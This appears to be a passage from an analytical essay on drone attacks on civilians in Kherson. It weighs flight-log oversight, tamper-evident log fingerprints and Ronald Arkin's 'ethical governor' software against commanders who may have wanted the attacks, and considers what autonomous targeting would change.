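Human Rights Watch recommends flight logs that would be open to military or other government oversight bodies with the authority to examine whether attacks are lawful. It also wants drone companies to help courts interpret the logs.

A drone's log typically records the time, the drone's position and height, the battery level and the operator's commands. In cases like those in Kherson, it would also need to record which crew was flying and when they released a munition, and ideally include the whole video. In Anastasia Pavlenko's case, a full recording could show whether the operator had watched her from the roof, and the log would show whether the battery was running low when they attacked.

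Logs would be even more useful for the attack on the ambulance crew on 28 October 2024. Two log entries could show whether the same operator had injured the two patients earlier that evening, and how long the second drone had been there. The full recording might show whether the operator had switched from the thermal camera to an ordinary one and could have seen the vehicle's markings.

Operators can't choose which flights go into an automatic log, so the logs would include flights that nobody posted about, such as those on which an operator followed a fire engine and then left. Investigators could work out how often operators broke off a pursuit, and whether some crews did so much more often than others. Logs could also help an innocent operator by showing that a commander had supplied the location of a military vehicle a few minutes before the strike.

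A flight log can't show what the operator believed. The record of a 300-metre pursuit of a cyclist looks the same whether the operator took her for a soldier or knew she was a civilian. To find out, investigators would also need the crew's messages and orders, which an army is even less likely to hand over than flight data.

The army would install the logging system and could also stop using it, delete the files or keep them secret. Russia may already have much of the data, since Colonel-General Teplinsky told the defence minister that his group's control system kept track of how it used its drones. Russia has not answered the Commission's written requests, so it would probably not answer a request for logs either. An oversight body inside the Russian government would be little help if the government or its generals were behind the attacks, because they would have a strong reason to keep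 secret any logs that could incriminate them.

Without the command's agreement, investigators can still examine a drone that crashes on the Ukrainian side, and the manufacturer can help them read its memory. A treaty could also require armies to deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with an outside body. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the files. It reveals nothing about the flights, but it no longer matches if anyone changes the files later. This wouldn't force a government to open its archives, but it would make it much harder to rewrite them unnoticed. That could matter years later, if there is a different government or an officer decides to talk.

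A log can't stop a munition in the air, so it protects civilians only if operators expect someone to read it and object. The operators in Kherson, or people close to them, were already publishing recordings of the attacks, so a secret record would have done little to deter them. A log would have been far more useful in an army that wanted to stop such attacks. An officer who saw the video of Pavlenko could have searched it for flights over that road on 28 September 2024 and probably identified the crew the same day.

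### Ronald Arkin's ethical governor

The third proposal is to let the machine say no. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out the best-known version in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He designed what he called an "ethical governor", a piece of software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. It works in stages:

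1. The governor checks the proposed attack against prohibitions taken from the law of war and the army's rules of engagement. If the attack breaks any of them, the robot can't fire.
2. It then checks whether the robot's orders actually require the attack. If they don't, the robot still can't fire.
3. Finally, it estimates the harm to civilians and weighs this against the military importance of the target. If the harm is too great, it looks for another weapon or firing position, and blocks the attack if none is acceptable.

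Arkin designed this check for robots that would attack without an operator, but an army could put a similar one on a piloted drone. The operator would still search for a target and give the command to attack, but the software could block it.

Arkin's main argument for it is that people behave badly in war. Frightened soldiers shoot too early and angry ones take revenge, while a robot has neither emotion and doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire in doubtful cases. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

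Fear explains little about the attacks in Kherson. Drone crews have reason to fear Ukrainian artillery and drones, but a woman on a bicycle several kilometres away was no danger to them. Hatred or revenge may explain more, given the insults in the captions, and a machine would not have had those feelings. But if the operators were following a rule that any moving car was a target, they could have obeyed it without anger, and a machine could follow the same rule.

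### Recognising a civilian

Most early critics of Arkin's proposal questioned whether a weapon could recognise civilians. Human Rights Watch illustrated the difficulty in 2012 with its example of the children with toy guns, and in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) it still argued that autonomous weapons could not interpret subtle cues in human behaviour. Being a civilian is a legal status that often cannot be seen. A man who looks like a civilian on his way to work may be a soldier on leave.

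Finding visible things, which is part of the problem, has become much easier. *SAM 3* (Carion and colleagues at Meta, 2025) presents a model that takes a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines every matching object in a picture or video. On Meta's own test, it was about twice as accurate as earlier systems. Similar software could plausibly find an ambulance or a person holding a rifle in clear daylight video, although a test on everyday images is weak evidence of how well it would work on footage from a moving drone in a war. But a phrase like "person taking a direct part in hostilities" doesn't describe what somebody looks like.

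However, the software might not need to recognise civilians. A designer could build in the legal presumption of civilian status, so that the software refuses to attack without positive evidence of a military target. Judging by the published footage, software that followed this rule properly would have refused the attacks on Pavlenko and on Petro's van. It would also have protected the vegetable seller without needing to interpret his gesture of holding up garlic.

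This version would still make mistakes. It might take an ambulance crew's beige body armour for a soldier's, or a long tool for a rifle. It would also let soldiers pass in ordinary cars, a consequence the law already accepts. On the thermal video from 28 October 2024, a program that looked for ambulance markings might have found none, while one that required evidence of soldiers would have had no basis for allowing the attack.

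How much protection the software gives civilians depends on the operator. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly allows an attack on one civilian in 20, and that a careful operator makes the same mistake equally often. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will fail for only one civilian in 400. In practice both would fail more often than that, because a blurred picture tends to mislead both. But if the operator wants to attack civilians, the software is the only check left, and it fails for one in 20. Good results with careful operators would therefore overstate how well the software works with malicious ones.

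### Who writes the rules

Even with nearly perfect recognition, the ethical governor would have a more basic weakness in Kherson. Its prohibitions come partly from the army's own rules of engagement, and someone in the army has to load them. A command that wanted the "red zones" enforced could define any vehicle inside them as hostile. The governor would then approve the attack on Petro's van without breaking any rule it had been given. Arkin also intended to let people override a refusal if they accepted responsibility for doing so. That is sensible when the software has made an obvious mistake, but it again makes the restriction depend on someone's good faith.

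A manufacturer could try to build the rules into its drones permanently, so that the army couldn't change them. DJI is a poor candidate because it doesn't design its drones to carry weapons. Russian forces or their suppliers add the munitions, so DJI would have to start designing for combat to limit how its drones are used there. Sudoplatov could build in the rules, but it works for the Russian military and would presumably install whatever the military wanted.

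A treaty could require such software on all armed drones, but inspectors would have to verify it on thousands of cheap aircraft, in an army that won't let UN investigators into the territory it occupies. This would be harder than counting missiles because a drone looks the same with or without the restriction.

The ethical governor would be most useful in an army whose commanders want to obey the law but whose operators sometimes break it. Corporal Suminin might have been such an operator if his commanders had wanted to spare civilians. But if the Commission is right that there was a policy behind the attacks in Kherson, then in most of them the operators were not defying their commanders.

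### If the drones had chosen the targets

If the Russian command had replaced its operators with drones that found and attacked targets by themselves, and had programmed them with the red-zone rule, the people in the cars would have been no safer. Some of the operators who followed rescue vehicles without hitting them may have decided not to attack, a decision that a drone with fixed instructions would not have made.

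Automation would also have removed witnesses. Every operator knows something about the orders and might one day refuse them, desert or send an incriminating message, as Suminin did to his brother. Arkin's survey suggests that many soldiers would keep quiet about a comrade's crime, but one soldier who speaks may be enough for a case. If each operator had a 2 per cent chance of giving evidence, independently of the others, the chance of at least one witness among 100 operators would be about 87 per cent. If five people supervised an automated system instead, the chance would be less than 10 per cent. The real chances are unknown, and operators who fear the same punishment do not decide independently, but a smaller group can keep a secret more easily.

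Much of the existing evidence is video that the operators needed to fly their drones. An autonomous drone wouldn't need to transmit video to anyone. It could still record everything, perhaps more completely than a human crew does, but the military command would hold the recording.

People also have limited attention. The operator who followed Pavlenko could not follow anyone else with the same care during that minute. An operator supervising ten drones at once, each pursuing a different person for a minute, would have an average of six seconds to watch each person. Equipment for controlling that many drones is already common enough for China to regulate it. According to Chen, the November rules cover certain radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft.

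Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation, a form of partial automation, raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their target from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. The improvement doesn't depend on whether the target is lawful. If the units attacking Kherson had used this technology, the same number of drones could have caused several times as many civilian casualties.

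The case for automation would be stronger if the command had wanted to obey the law. The command that gave the operators their orders would also have chosen the drone's program, and there is no good reason to assume that it would have chosen a lawful one after allowing the red-zone rule to circulate for months. A drone that attacked only identifiable military equipment, and held fire when identification was uncertain, could have been safer for people in Antonivka than an operator like Suminin. Arkin's argument is strongest when it compares such a drone with a soldier who breaks the rules.
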